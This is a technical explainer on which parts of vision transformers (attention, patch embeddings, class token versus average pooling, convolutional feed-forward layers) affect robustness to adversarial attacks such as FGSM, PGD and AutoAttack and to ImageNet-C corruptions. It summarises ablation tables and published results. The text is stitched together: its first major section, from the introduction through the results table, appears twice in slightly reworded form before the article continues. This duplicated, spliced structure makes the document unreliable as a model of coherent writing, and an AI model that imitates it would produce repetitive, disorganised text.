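# Which parts of a vision transformer make it robust: attention, positional embeddings and token mixers

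## What are the parts of a vision transformer, and how is their robustness tested?

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that classifies images. It cuts a picture into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of similar layers that combine information across patches. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, until then used mostly for language, to images with as few changes as possible. Convolutional networks (CNNs), which dominated the field at the time, instead slide small learned filters across the picture.

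Vision transformers (ViTs) and convolutional neural networks (CNNs) both fail easily. An attacker can change the predicted label by shifting every pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice, provided the shifts are in the right directions. Noise, blur and snow also reduce accuracy. "Robustness" covers resistance to either attacks or such corruptions. Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, found that ViTs held up better than CNNs against small attacks. This advantage could come from self-attention, the transformer's signature component and the obvious candidate, or from the several other ways ViTs differ from CNNs, including how they are usually trained.

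### One image through the network

Splitting a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels into patches of 16 by 16 gives 224 × 224 / 16² = 196 patches, each holding 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. One learned matrix $E$, the patch embedding, maps each patch to a vector of length $D$, called a token. In ViT-Base, the 86-million-parameter version, $D$ also happens to be 768.

Nothing in a token records where its patch lay in the picture. The network therefore adds a positional embedding, a learned vector for each place in the sequence. Before training, these vectors carry no information about the two-dimensional layout; the network has to learn from data that patch 15 sits above patch 29. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also put an extra learned vector, the class token, at the front, which makes 197 tokens:

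$$z_0 = [x_{\text{class}};\ x_1E;\ x_2E;\ \dots;\ x_{196}E] + E_{\text{pos}}$$

Then come the blocks, twelve of them in ViT-Base. Each one performs two steps:

$$z' = \text{MSA}(\text{LN}(z)) + z, \qquad z_{\text{next}} = \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z')) + z'$$

LN is layer normalisation, which rescales each token to a standard range. MSA is multi-head self-attention, the step where tokens exchange information. The MLP is a small two-layer feed-forward network that processes each token separately, widening it from 768 numbers to 3,072 and then narrowing it back to 768. The "$+\,z$" and "$+\,z'$" are residual connections, so each step adds a correction to the token instead of replacing it.

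After the last block, a classifier takes the class token as input and outputs a score for each category. Many later designs drop the class token and average the patch tokens instead, as CNNs do with their feature maps.

Most experiments on individual components start from DeiT, which keeps the ViT architecture but can be trained on ImageNet alone, a standard dataset of 1.3 million images in a thousand categories, using heavy data augmentation. DeiT comes in tiny, small and base sizes (DeiT-Ti, DeiT-S and DeiT-B).

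### Attention, and what else could go in its place

The attention formula comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017):

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Three learned matrices turn each token into a query, a key and a value, all vectors of length $d$. Stacking them over the $N$ tokens gives $Q$, $K$ and $V$. Entry $(i,j)$ of $QK^\top$ is the dot product of token $i$'s query with token $j$'s key, which measures how well the two match. Dividing these products by $\sqrt{d}$ gives the attention logits and keeps them in a range where training still has usable gradients. The softmax exponentiates each row of logits and normalises it to sum to one, which gives the weights $a_{ij}$. The output for token $i$ is $\sum_j a_{ij}v_j$, a weighted average of all the tokens' values. Multi-head attention runs several such computations in parallel on smaller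 vectors; ViT-Base has twelve heads.

Since the feed-forward network handles tokens one at a time, attention is the only place in the block where one patch can influence another. That makes it natural to ask what happens if something else does this job. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *MetaFormer Is Actually What You Need for Vision*, wrote the block with the slot left open:

$$Y = \text{TokenMixer}(\text{Norm}(X)) + X, \qquad Z = \sigma(\text{Norm}(Y)W_1)W_2 + Y$$

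Here $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, and $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the feed-forward weights. Using attention as the token mixer gives a transformer. Using plain average pooling instead still gives a competitive classifier, which suggests that much of a ViT's clean accuracy comes from the rest of the block. This result leaves open whether the rest of the block also makes a ViT robust.

The usual candidates for the slot differ in where the mixing weights come from and how far they reach:

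| Token mixer | Mixing weights | Reach in one layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-attention | recomputed from the tokens for every image | all patches |
| MLP across positions | learned, then the same for every image | all patches |
| Convolution | learned, then the same for every image and every location | nearby patches |
| Average pooling | equal, with nothing to learn | nearby patches |

An attacker who perturbs an image changes both the values that attention (the first row) averages and the proportions in which it averages them. In the other three rows, the proportions stay fixed. The changing proportions could make attention fragile, or they could let it down-weight damaged patches. We can't tell which from the formula alone.

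### How the attacks work

Croce and Hein (2020) give the standard definition of an adversarial example in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. If a classifier correctly labels an image $x$ as class $c$, an adversarial example is a valid image $z$ within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ that it assigns to another class. The distance in the ViT literature is nearly always the largest change to any single pixel value. Papers write $\epsilon$ as a fraction of 255 because ordinary images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. An $\epsilon$ of 1/255 is one step on that scale.

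How can one step be enough? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, answered with a linear model. Suppose its weights have average magnitude $m$ and there are $n$ inputs. Push each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign and the output moves by $\epsilon m n$. The individual change stays at $\epsilon$ while the total grows with $n$, and a 224 by 224 colour image has about 150,000 inputs. Real networks aren't linear, but they are close enough to it over short distances for the same trick to work, with the gradient of the loss $L$ standing in for the weights:

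$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), where $\theta$ denotes the network's parameters and $y$ the true label. It takes one step and requires one gradient computation.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$, recomputes the gradient after each, and clips the result back into the allowed range whenever it strays outside:

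$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

PGD can still fail, and Croce and Hein trace some failures to its fixed step size and others to the usual cross-entropy loss. When a model puts almost all its probability on the right class, the computer rounds the gradient of that loss to zero and the attack stalls. PGD began to work against one published defence on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 by 32 pixel images, after they divided the class scores by a constant, which doesn't change the model's decisions.

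Croce and Hein's AutoAttack combines four attacks and needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss unaffected by the scale of the scores. The third, FAB, uses gradients to look for the smallest change that flips the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead queries the model with modified images, up to 5,000 times in this set-up. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and got lower accuracy than the original papers reported in all but two cases, by more than ten points for 13 of the models. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, adopted AutoAttack as its standard test and listed over 120 defended models by 2022, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

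FGSM and PGD in their basic form are white-box attacks, meaning the attacker has the network's weights and can compute its gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a different network and applies it to the target. Transfer attacks are normally weaker, so if one does more damage than a white-box attack, the white-box attack was probably using uninformative gradients.

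### What the scores count

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still labels correctly under a stated attack and $\epsilon$. It is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst possible attack at that $\epsilon$, because a better attack might make the model mislabel more images.

Like robust accuracy, attack success rate measures how a model performs under attack, but it counts the model's errors instead of its correct answers. Some papers calculate it over all test images, and others only over the images the model classified correctly before the attack. A model with 80% clean accuracy and 40% robust accuracy has an attack success rate of 60% by the first method and 50% by the second.

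For corruptions the standard test is ImageNet-C, by Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It applies 15 corruptions (kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage such as JPEG compression) at five severities to the ImageNet validation images. For each corruption $c$ one adds up the model's error rates $E_{s,c}$ over the severities $s$ and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an old CNN that serves as a reference:

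$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors, expressed as a percentage. Lower is better. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, scores 76.7.

A model can lower its mCE just by being more accurate on all images. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that when they measured only the increase in error over clean images, the apparent progress from AlexNet to ResNet disappeared. Retention, which is corrupted accuracy divided by clean accuracy, also corrects for this, but has the opposite bias. For example, a model whose accuracy falls from 70% to 52.5% has a retention of 75%, while one that falls from 80% to 56% has a retention of only 70%, even though it labels more corrupted images correctly.

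A model's corruption score can also reflect training on similar distortions. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the ImageNet-C corruptions, but RandAugment, a common augmentation for ViTs, includes transformations that overlap with them.

### When the scores disagree

In *Towards Robust Vision Transformer*, Mao, Qi and colleagues (2021) tested many published architectures to find components for a more robust design, RVT. Three of the models they tested are shown below, all similar in size and with ordinary training on ImageNet. The attacks use $\epsilon$ = 1/255, and PGD takes five steps.

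| Model | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under PGD | mCE (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeiT-S | 79.9 | 40.7 | 16.7 | 54.6 |
| T2T-ViT_t-14 | 81.7 | 40.9 | 11.4 | 53.2 |
| TNT-S | 81.5 | 33.2 | 4.2 | 53.1 |

T2T-ViT merges neighbouring tokens step by step before the main blocks, and TNT adds a small transformer inside each patch. The ranking of the models in the table by mCE is exactly the reverse of their ranking under PGD. The mCE differences are small, so I would conclude only that TNT-S is no worse than DeiT-S on corruptions, while its accuracy under PGD is a quarter of DeiT-S's.

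## What are the parts of a vision transformer, and how is their robustness tested?

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that classifies images. It cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of similar layers that combine information across patches. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, until then used mostly for language, to images with as few changes as possible. Convolutional networks (CNNs), which dominated computer vision at the time, instead slide small learned filters across the image.

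Small changes to an image can make both ViTs and CNNs misclassify it. An attacker can change the predicted label by shifting every pixel in a carefully chosen direction, by an amount too small for a person to notice. Noise, blur and snow also reduce accuracy, with no attacker involved. "Robustness" covers resistance to either kind of change. Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, found that ViTs withstood small attacks better than CNNs. Several differences between the networks could explain this result. The most obvious is self-attention, the transformer's signature component, but ViTs differ from CNNs in several other design choices and are usually trained differently as well.

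### One image through the network

Dividing a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels into patches of 16 by 16 gives 224 × 224 / 16² = 196 patches, each holding 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The same learned matrix $E$, the patch embedding, maps each patch to a vector of length $D$, called a token. In ViT-Base, the 86-million-parameter version, $D$ happens to be 768 as well.

Nothing in a token records where its patch lay in the picture. The network therefore adds a positional embedding, a learned vector for each place in the sequence. Before training, these vectors carry no information about the two-dimensional layout; the network has to learn from data that patch 15 sits directly above patch 29. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also put an extra learned vector, the class token, at the front, which makes 197 tokens:

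$$z_0 = [x_{\text{class}};\ x_1E;\ x_2E;\ \dots;\ x_{196}E] + E_{\text{pos}}$$

Then come the blocks, twelve of them in ViT-Base. Each one performs two steps:

$$z' = \text{MSA}(\text{LN}(z)) + z, \qquad z_{\text{next}} = \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z')) + z'$$

LN is layer normalisation, which rescales each token to a standard range. MSA is multi-head self-attention, the step where tokens exchange information. The MLP is a small two-layer feed-forward network that processes each token separately, widening it from 768 numbers to 3,072 and then narrowing it back to 768. The "$+\,z$" and "$+\,z'$" are residual connections, which add each step's output to the existing token instead of replacing the token.

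After the last block, a classifier uses the final state of the class token to compute a score for each category. Some later designs drop the class token and average the patch tokens instead, much as CNNs average their feature maps.

Many experiments on individual components start from DeiT, which keeps the ViT architecture. With heavy data augmentation, it can be trained on only the 1.3 million images of ImageNet, a standard dataset with a thousand categories. It comes in tiny, small and base sizes (DeiT-Ti, DeiT-S and DeiT-B).

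### Attention, and what else could go in its place

The attention formula comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017):

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Three learned matrices turn each token into a query, a key and a value, all vectors of length $d$. Stacking them over the $N$ tokens gives $Q$, $K$ and $V$. Entry $(i,j)$ of $QK^\top$ is the dot product of token $i$'s query with token $j$'s key, which measures how well the two match. Dividing these products by $\sqrt{d}$ gives the attention logits and keeps them in a range where training still has usable gradients. The softmax exponentiates each row of logits and normalises it to sum to one, giving the weights $a_{ij}$. Token $i$ then receives $\sum_j a_{ij}v_j$, a weighted average of the value vectors. Multi-head attention runs several such computations in parallel on smaller vectors;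 ViT-Base has twelve heads.

Since the feed-forward network handles tokens one at a time, attention is the only place in the block where one patch can influence another. It is natural to ask what happens if some other operation does this job. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *MetaFormer Is Actually What You Need for Vision*, wrote the block with the slot left open and named the result MetaFormer:

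$$Y = \text{TokenMixer}(\text{Norm}(X)) + X, \qquad Z = \sigma(\text{Norm}(Y)W_1)W_2 + Y$$

Here $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function and $W_1$, $W_2$ are the feed-forward weights. When the token mixer is attention, this is a transformer. Yu and colleagues used plain average pooling instead and still got a competitive classifier, which suggests that much of a ViT's clean accuracy, though not necessarily its robustness, comes from the rest of the block.

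The usual candidates for the slot differ in where the mixing weights come from and how far they reach:

| Token mixer | Mixing weights | Reach in one layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-attention | recomputed from the tokens for every image | all patches |
| MLP across positions | learned, then the same for every image | all patches |
| Convolution | learned, then the same for every image and location | nearby patches |
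| Average pooling | equal, with nothing to learn | nearby patches |

Perturbing an image changes both the values that attention averages and the weight each value gets. With an MLP, a convolution or pooling, the weights don't depend on the image. This difference could make attention fragile, or it could let the network give damaged patches less weight, and the formula alone doesn't show which.

### How the attacks work

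Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the standard definition of an adversarial example. If a classifier labels an image $x$ correctly, an adversarial example is a valid image $z$ within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ that the classifier puts in a different class. Distance usually means the largest change to any single pixel value. Papers often write $\epsilon$ as a fraction of 255 because ordinary images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so 1/255 is one step on that scale.

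How can one step be enough? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, answered with a linear model. Suppose its weights have average magnitude $m$ and there are $n$ inputs. Push each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign and the output moves by $\epsilon m n$. The individual change stays at $\epsilon$ while the total grows with $n$, and a 224 by 224 colour image has about 150,000 inputs. Real networks aren't linear, but they are close enough to it over short distances for the same trick to work, with the gradient of the loss $L$ standing in for the weights:

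$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $y$ for the true label. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step and requires one gradient computation.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$, recomputes the gradient after each, and clips the result back into the allowed range whenever it strays outside:

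$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

PGD can still fail, which Croce and Hein trace in some cases to its fixed step size and in others to the usual cross-entropy loss. When a model puts almost all its probability on the right class, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero in computer arithmetic and the attack stalls. PGD began to work against one published defence for CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel images, after they divided the model's class scores by a constant, which doesn't change its decisions.

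AutoAttack combines four attacks and needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that doesn't change when the model's scores are rescaled. FAB, which also uses gradients, searches for the smallest image change that alters the predicted label. Square Attack needs no gradients and instead queries the model with modified images, up to 5,000 times in this set-up. In tests on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, all but two had lower accuracy under AutoAttack than the papers had reported, and the drop exceeded 10% for 13 of them. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, adopted AutoAttack to measure robustness and covered more than 120 defended models by the time of *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

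FGSM and PGD in their basic form are white-box attacks, so the attacker has the network's weights and can compute its gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a different network and applies it to the target. Transfer attacks are normally weaker, so they can also be used to check white-box results. If a transfer attack does more damage than a white-box attack, the white-box attack was probably relying on uninformative gradients.

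### What the scores count

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still labels correctly under a stated attack and $\epsilon$. Any measured value is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy at that $\epsilon$, because a better attack might make the model mislabel more images.

Attack success rate measures how often an attack makes the model fail, so it carries the same information as robust accuracy, but papers calculate it differently. Some use all test images and count those the model already misclassified as successes, while others use only the images it classified correctly before the attack. For a model with 80% clean accuracy and 40% robust accuracy, the first method gives a success rate of 60% and the second gives 50%.

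For corruptions the standard test is ImageNet-C, from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It applies 15 corruptions (kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage such as JPEG compression) at five severities to the ImageNet validation images. For each corruption $c$ one adds up the model's error rates $E_{s,c}$ over the severities $s$ and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an old CNN that serves as a reference:

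$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the mean over the 15 corruptions, expressed as a percentage, and lower is better. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, scores 76.7.

A model can lower its mCE just by being more accurate on all images. When Hendrycks and Dietterich measured only the increase in error over clean images, the apparent progress from AlexNet to ResNet disappeared. Retention, which is corrupted accuracy divided by clean accuracy, also corrects for this, but it can favor a less accurate model. A model whose accuracy falls from 70% to 52.5% retains 75%, while one that falls from 80% to 56% retains only 70% but still labels more corrupted images correctly.

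Augmentation makes the corruption score even harder to interpret. ImageNet-C is for testing, and its creators discourage training on its corruptions. But Mao, Qi and colleagues point out in *Towards Robust Vision Transformer* (2021) that RandAugment, a common augmentation for ViTs, includes transformations that conflict with this rule.

### When the scores disagree

Mao and colleagues tested many published architectures while developing RVT, a more robust design. The table gives their results for three models of similar size, all trained without adversarial training. The attacks use $\epsilon$ = 1/255, and PGD takes five steps.

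| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Under FGSM (%) | Under PGD (%) | mCE (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeiT-S | 79.9 | 40.7 | 16.7 | 54.6 |
| T2T-ViT_t-14 | 81.7 | 40.9 | 11.4 | 53.2 |
| TNT-S | 81.5 | 33.2 | 4.2 | 53.1 |

T2T-ViT merges neighbouring tokens step by step before the main blocks, and TNT adds a small transformer inside each patch. In the table, the models' ranking by mCE is the exact reverse of their ranking by accuracy under PGD. The mCE differences are small, so the safe conclusion is that TNT-S is no worse than DeiT-S on corruptions, but its accuracy under PGD is a quarter of DeiT-S's.

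Corruption robustness and adversarial robustness can differ because the first is an average over kinds of damage chosen without regard to the model, while the second is the worst case over tiny changes tailored to it. Random noise almost never points in the direction of the gradient, which FGSM uses to choose its changes. In experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, a network for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images at $\epsilon$ = 0.25. Training on random noise of the same size reduced the error only to 86.2%, while training on FGSM images reduced it to 17.9%. A model that classifies images correctly under every change of up to 1/255 per pixel may still fail on fog, which changes pixels by far more.

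The FGSM column can also mislead, since DeiT-S and T2T-ViT look tied there but are more than five points apart under five-step PGD. FGSM takes a single step, assuming that the loss is linear across the allowed range. Where the loss curves, that step can miss a nearby perturbation that would change the prediction. The amount of curvature varies between architectures, so this error doesn't cancel out when comparing them.

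PGD can also overstate a model's robustness. Shao and colleagues attacked published, normally trained ImageNet models at $\epsilon$ = 0.001, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Under 40-step PGD, a plain ViT-S/16 kept 55.4% accuracy and Swin-S/4, a variant that confines attention to local windows, kept 40.0%. Under AutoAttack, the ViT kept 48.1% and Swin 7.9%.

### Perturbation size and adversarial training

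That radius of 0.001 is about a quarter of 1/255, a smaller change than an ordinary image file can store. Researchers use such small radii because normally trained models lose almost all their accuracy at larger ones. At 0.01, or about 2.5/255, every ImageNet model that Shao and colleagues tested had accuracy below 4% under PGD and below 1% under AutoAttack. At 4/255, all of them would score roughly zero, so the test couldn't show which components help.

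DeiT-S's 16.7% in the table above comes from five steps of PGD at a radius of 1/255, or about 0.004. Shao and colleagues tested a DeiT-S checkpoint with AutoAttack, and it kept 1.2% accuracy at 0.003 and 0.0% at 0.005. The test images and possibly the weights differ, but even at 1/255, a strong attack would probably remove most of the accuracy that separates normally trained models. Scores from weak attacks can still show which architectures are harder to fool with little computation, but they don't show that a model is secure.

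Models that do survive larger perturbations get there by adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated it as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

For each batch of training images, PGD searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that raises the loss most, and training then updates the network's weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. The extra gradients require much more computation than standard training. The best CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way kept 46% accuracy against white-box PGD, where the attacker has access to the network's weights, and 64% against transfer attacks, where the attacker computes the perturbations on another network.

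Attacking a normally trained model at 1/255 and an adversarially trained one at 4/255 are tests that differ in more than perturbation size. The first measures whatever smoothness the network gained without being trained for it. Adversarial training has already removed the easy weaknesses, so the second measures how well the architecture can fit the data while resisting attacks, which Mądry and colleagues found takes considerably more capacity than fitting clean images. A component could easily improve only one of these scores.

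### Ablations and whole-model comparisons

In an ablation, researchers change one component, retrain the model with the same data and recipe, and compare the two versions. For example, Mao and colleagues trained DeiT-Ti with and without its class token. If the scores differ by more than the usual variation between training runs, the component is responsible for the difference, at least in that network.

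Comparing two published models is much weaker evidence. Shao and colleagues found that ViT-S/16 beats T2T-ViT-14 by 35 points under AutoAttack at 0.001. The two models make tokens differently, but they also differ in depth, parameters (49 million against 22 million) and pre-training data (14 million images for the ViT and none for the T2T model). Shao and colleagues deliberately chose separately tuned checkpoints because one shared recipe might favour some architectures. That concern is fair, but the comparison can't show how much each difference contributed to the gap.

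Training alone can produce a gap that large. Their results include three base-size models with the same 12-layer architecture and 16-pixel patches, whose accuracy under AutoAttack at 0.001 differed by up to 39 points. The DeiT version kept 20.4%, the original ViT with its extra pre-training kept 39.8%, and a version trained with sharpness-aware minimisation kept 59.8%. Sharpness-aware minimisation seeks weights whose loss stays low when the weights shift a little.

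Ablations have weaknesses too. A new component often adds parameters or computation, and the shared training recipe has usually been tuned for the baseline. Mao and colleagues also ran their one-at-a-time tests on DeiT-Ti, a model with 5.7 million parameters, and an effect found there may shrink or disappear in a network fifteen times the size.

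## Which parts raise or lower robustness when changed one at a time?

The most complete set of ablations comes from Mao and colleagues, who tested DeiT-Ti without adversarial training in 2021. The attacks were again FGSM and five-step PGD at 1/255, with a PGD step size of 0.5/255.

Their main text gives only clean accuracy and accuracy under FGSM, on the grounds that their benchmarks mostly agree with one another. The PGD and ImageNet-C figures are in an appendix, where the agreement is patchier. Here are both sets together, for the changes that touch a single component:

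| Change to DeiT-Ti | Clean (%) | FGSM (%) | PGD (%) | mCE (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 72.2 | 22.3 | 6.2 | 71.1 |
| Convolutional patch embedding | 73.6 | 23.2 | 6.8 | 69.2 |
| Tokens-to-tokens patch embedding | 74.9 | 25.4 | 4.7 | 69.6 |
| Attention within local windows | 69.1 | 21.0 | 9.0 | 76.9 |
| Convolution in the feed-forward network | 73.9 | 31.9 | 12.7 | 65.0 |
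| Average pooling instead of class token | 72.4 | 28.4 | 12.0 | 70.0 |

There is one number per variant and no spread over repeated training runs, so differences of half a point probably mean nothing. (The same study also compared ways of encoding position and found little difference between the usual ones.)

The two largest gains under attack come from parts that have nothing to do with how attention computes its weights.

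### Convolution in the feed-forward network

Mao and colleagues followed two earlier designs, LocalViT and CeiT, and put a depth-wise convolution inside the feed-forward network. Between the layer that widens the tokens and the layer that narrows them again, the network lays them out in their 14 by 14 grid and runs a small filter over each channel separately, so every token picks up something from its neighbours. Tian, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Deeper Insights into the Robustness of ViTs towards Common Corruptions*, write the same step as

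$$\text{FFN}(z) = W_2\,\text{GELU}\big(\text{DWConv}(W_1 z)\big)$$

where GELU is the nonlinear function and the class token, which has no place in the grid, skips the convolution.

Adding convolutional filters to the blocks of DeiT-Ti raised accuracy under FGSM by almost ten points, doubled it under PGD, and cut the mCE by 6.1. No other change in the table matched it on any of the three measures. Higher clean accuracy can't fully explain these gains, because the tokens-to-tokens embedding raised clean accuracy more but improved robustness far less. Extra parameters can't explain them either, because 3 by 3 filters on 768 channels in twelve blocks would add only about 83,000 weights to a network of 5.7 million.

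Mao and colleagues suggest that the convolution helps because it lets neighbouring tokens exchange information and, unlike local attention, leaves long-range attention intact. Both reasons are plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate them from other effects of a convolution, such as smoothing. The convolution adds a second token mixer beside attention, with weights that are the same for every image, and it improved robustness more than any change the study made to attention itself. This result fits somewhat poorly with the view that self-attention is what makes ViTs robust.

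Tian and colleagues repeated the test on larger networks, using the DeiT training recipe and measuring corruption robustness. In DeiT-S, the convolution lowered the mCE from 54.6 to 52.4, while clean accuracy barely changed (79.8% before, 79.9% after). In Swin-T, which uses window attention, it lowered the mCE from 62.0 to 55.3. The convolution therefore improved robustness in an independent test too, though the gain in DeiT-S was about a third of the gain in DeiT-Ti. Filters computed from the class token, which change with the image, did no better than fixed ones, with an mCE of 53.3 for DeiT-S and 55.3 for Swin-T.

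They tried the convolution because of a puzzle about PVT, a transformer that starts with many small patches and merges them as it goes. Its first version is unusually bad on corrupted images, but the second isn't, with mCE falling from 66.9 to 52.6 at the small size. The second version differs mainly in having a convolution in the feed-forward network and patches that overlap.

None of this tests the gain under PGD, which rests on one pair of tiny models.

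### Class token or average pooling

Replacing the class token with an average over the patch tokens raises clean accuracy only slightly, from 72.2% to 72.4%. Accuracy rises by 6.1 points under FGSM and nearly doubles under PGD, to 12.0%.

The benefit seems specific to gradient attacks, because the change has almost no effect on the other benchmarks. Mean corruption error (mCE) falls by 1.1 points. Accuracy stays within 0.1 point of the baseline on ImageNet-R, a set of images in unusual styles, and on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of sketches.

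Mao and colleagues attribute the gain from averaging the tokens to translation invariance, because an average doesn't depend on where in the image a feature appears, while a class token might. This explanation seems weak. The average ignores the order of the tokens, but each token still carries an absolute positional embedding, so moving an object across the image changes the vectors being averaged. One would also expect a network that had become properly tolerant of shifts to gain more than 0.2 points on clean images.

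A more promising explanation is that an average is just harder to move. Ennadir, Smirnov and colleagues (2025), in *Pool Me Wisely*, worked this out for a simplified transformer with one attention layer. Suppose an input changes by at most $\epsilon$, and let $\gamma$ be an upper bound on the probability that the pooled output then moves by more than $\sigma$. For $n$ tokens they get

$$\gamma_{\text{average}} = \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma\sqrt{n}}\,C, \qquad \gamma_{\text{single token}} = \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\,C$$

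with the same constant $C$, which depends on the sizes of the weight matrices. With 196 patches the bound for the average is 14 times smaller. When they added Gaussian noise to inputs of real models, the average-pooled output did stay comparatively stable, while the output of sum pooling moved quickly.

Does this account for the doubling under PGD? Probably not on its own. The factor of $\sqrt{n}$ comes from holding the total change across all tokens fixed and spreading it over the average. If the tokens shift in random directions, the shifts mostly cancel and the average moves about a fourteenth as far as each token did. But an attacker picks the directions. If the perturbation pushes every token by the same vector $v$, the average moves by exactly $v$, and having 196 tokens is no protection at all. So the theory predicts a large benefit against random noise and a smaller one against an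 attack, whereas in DeiT-Ti the attack column improved and the corruption column barely did. (Most of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C aren't pixel noise, which softens the conflict somewhat.)

*Robust Noise Attenuation via Adaptive Pooling of Transformer Outputs* (Brothers, 2025) examines how much useful signal remains after pooling when some tokens are "noise", meaning irrelevant to the task, such as background patches. On a synthetic task, the class token did slightly worse than average pooling at every noise level. In a ViT, replacing the class token with average pooling raised accuracy from 84.5% to 87.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 55.6% to 59.6% on CIFAR-100. The best results came from a pooling layer that uses attention to weight the tokens, with a query taken either from the central patches or from the mean of all patches.

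The advantage in clean accuracy isn't general, though. In tests by Ennadir and colleagues, a small ViT was more accurate with a class token than with averaging on ImageNet-100 (87.8% against 86.9%) and on a dataset of bird species (77.5% against 71.5%), but less accurate on a dataset of scenes (54.5% against 56.9%). These mixed results and the 0.2-point difference in DeiT-Ti make clean accuracy a poor reason to prefer either head. The PGD figure is the reason to prefer averaging, and neither of the 2025 studies explains it.

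### Patch embedding

Mao and colleagues tried replacing DeiT's linear patch embedding with either a light convolutional stem or T2T-ViT's tokens-to-tokens embedding, which uses self-attention among neighbouring pixels. Both replacements are meant to pick up fine structure, such as edges and corners, before the main blocks. The team concluded that low-level features help robustness and that the tokens-to-tokens embedding is the best of the three.

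The tokens-to-tokens embedding is the most robust under FGSM but the least robust under PGD, where its accuracy is 4.7%, against 6.2% for the plain linear map. Mao and colleagues point this out in their appendix as a warning against relying on a few benchmarks, but they left the conclusion in the main text unchanged. They chose the convolutional stem for their own design because the computation for the tokens-to-tokens embedding grows quadratically with image size, though the PGD result would have been a better reason.

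The reversal seems to extend beyond one tiny model. Among the published networks tested, the larger T2T-ViT_t-24 matches DeiT-B under FGSM (46.7% against 46.4%) but falls behind under PGD (17.5% against 21.3%), and the smaller T2T-ViT and DeiT-S show the same pattern. PGD is the better guide to robustness, and by that measure this embedding makes the network easier to attack.

Shao and colleagues used stronger attacks and reached the opposite conclusion about low-level features. They split a PGD perturbation by frequency and applied only the high or only the low frequencies. The original ViT resisted high-frequency perturbations, which change sharply from pixel to pixel, better than CNNs did. Variants with tokens-to-tokens or ResNet modules at the front lost much of this resistance. They argue that these modules lead the network to use fine patterns that correlate with the labels, which raises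 clean accuracy but gives an attacker those patterns to exploit.

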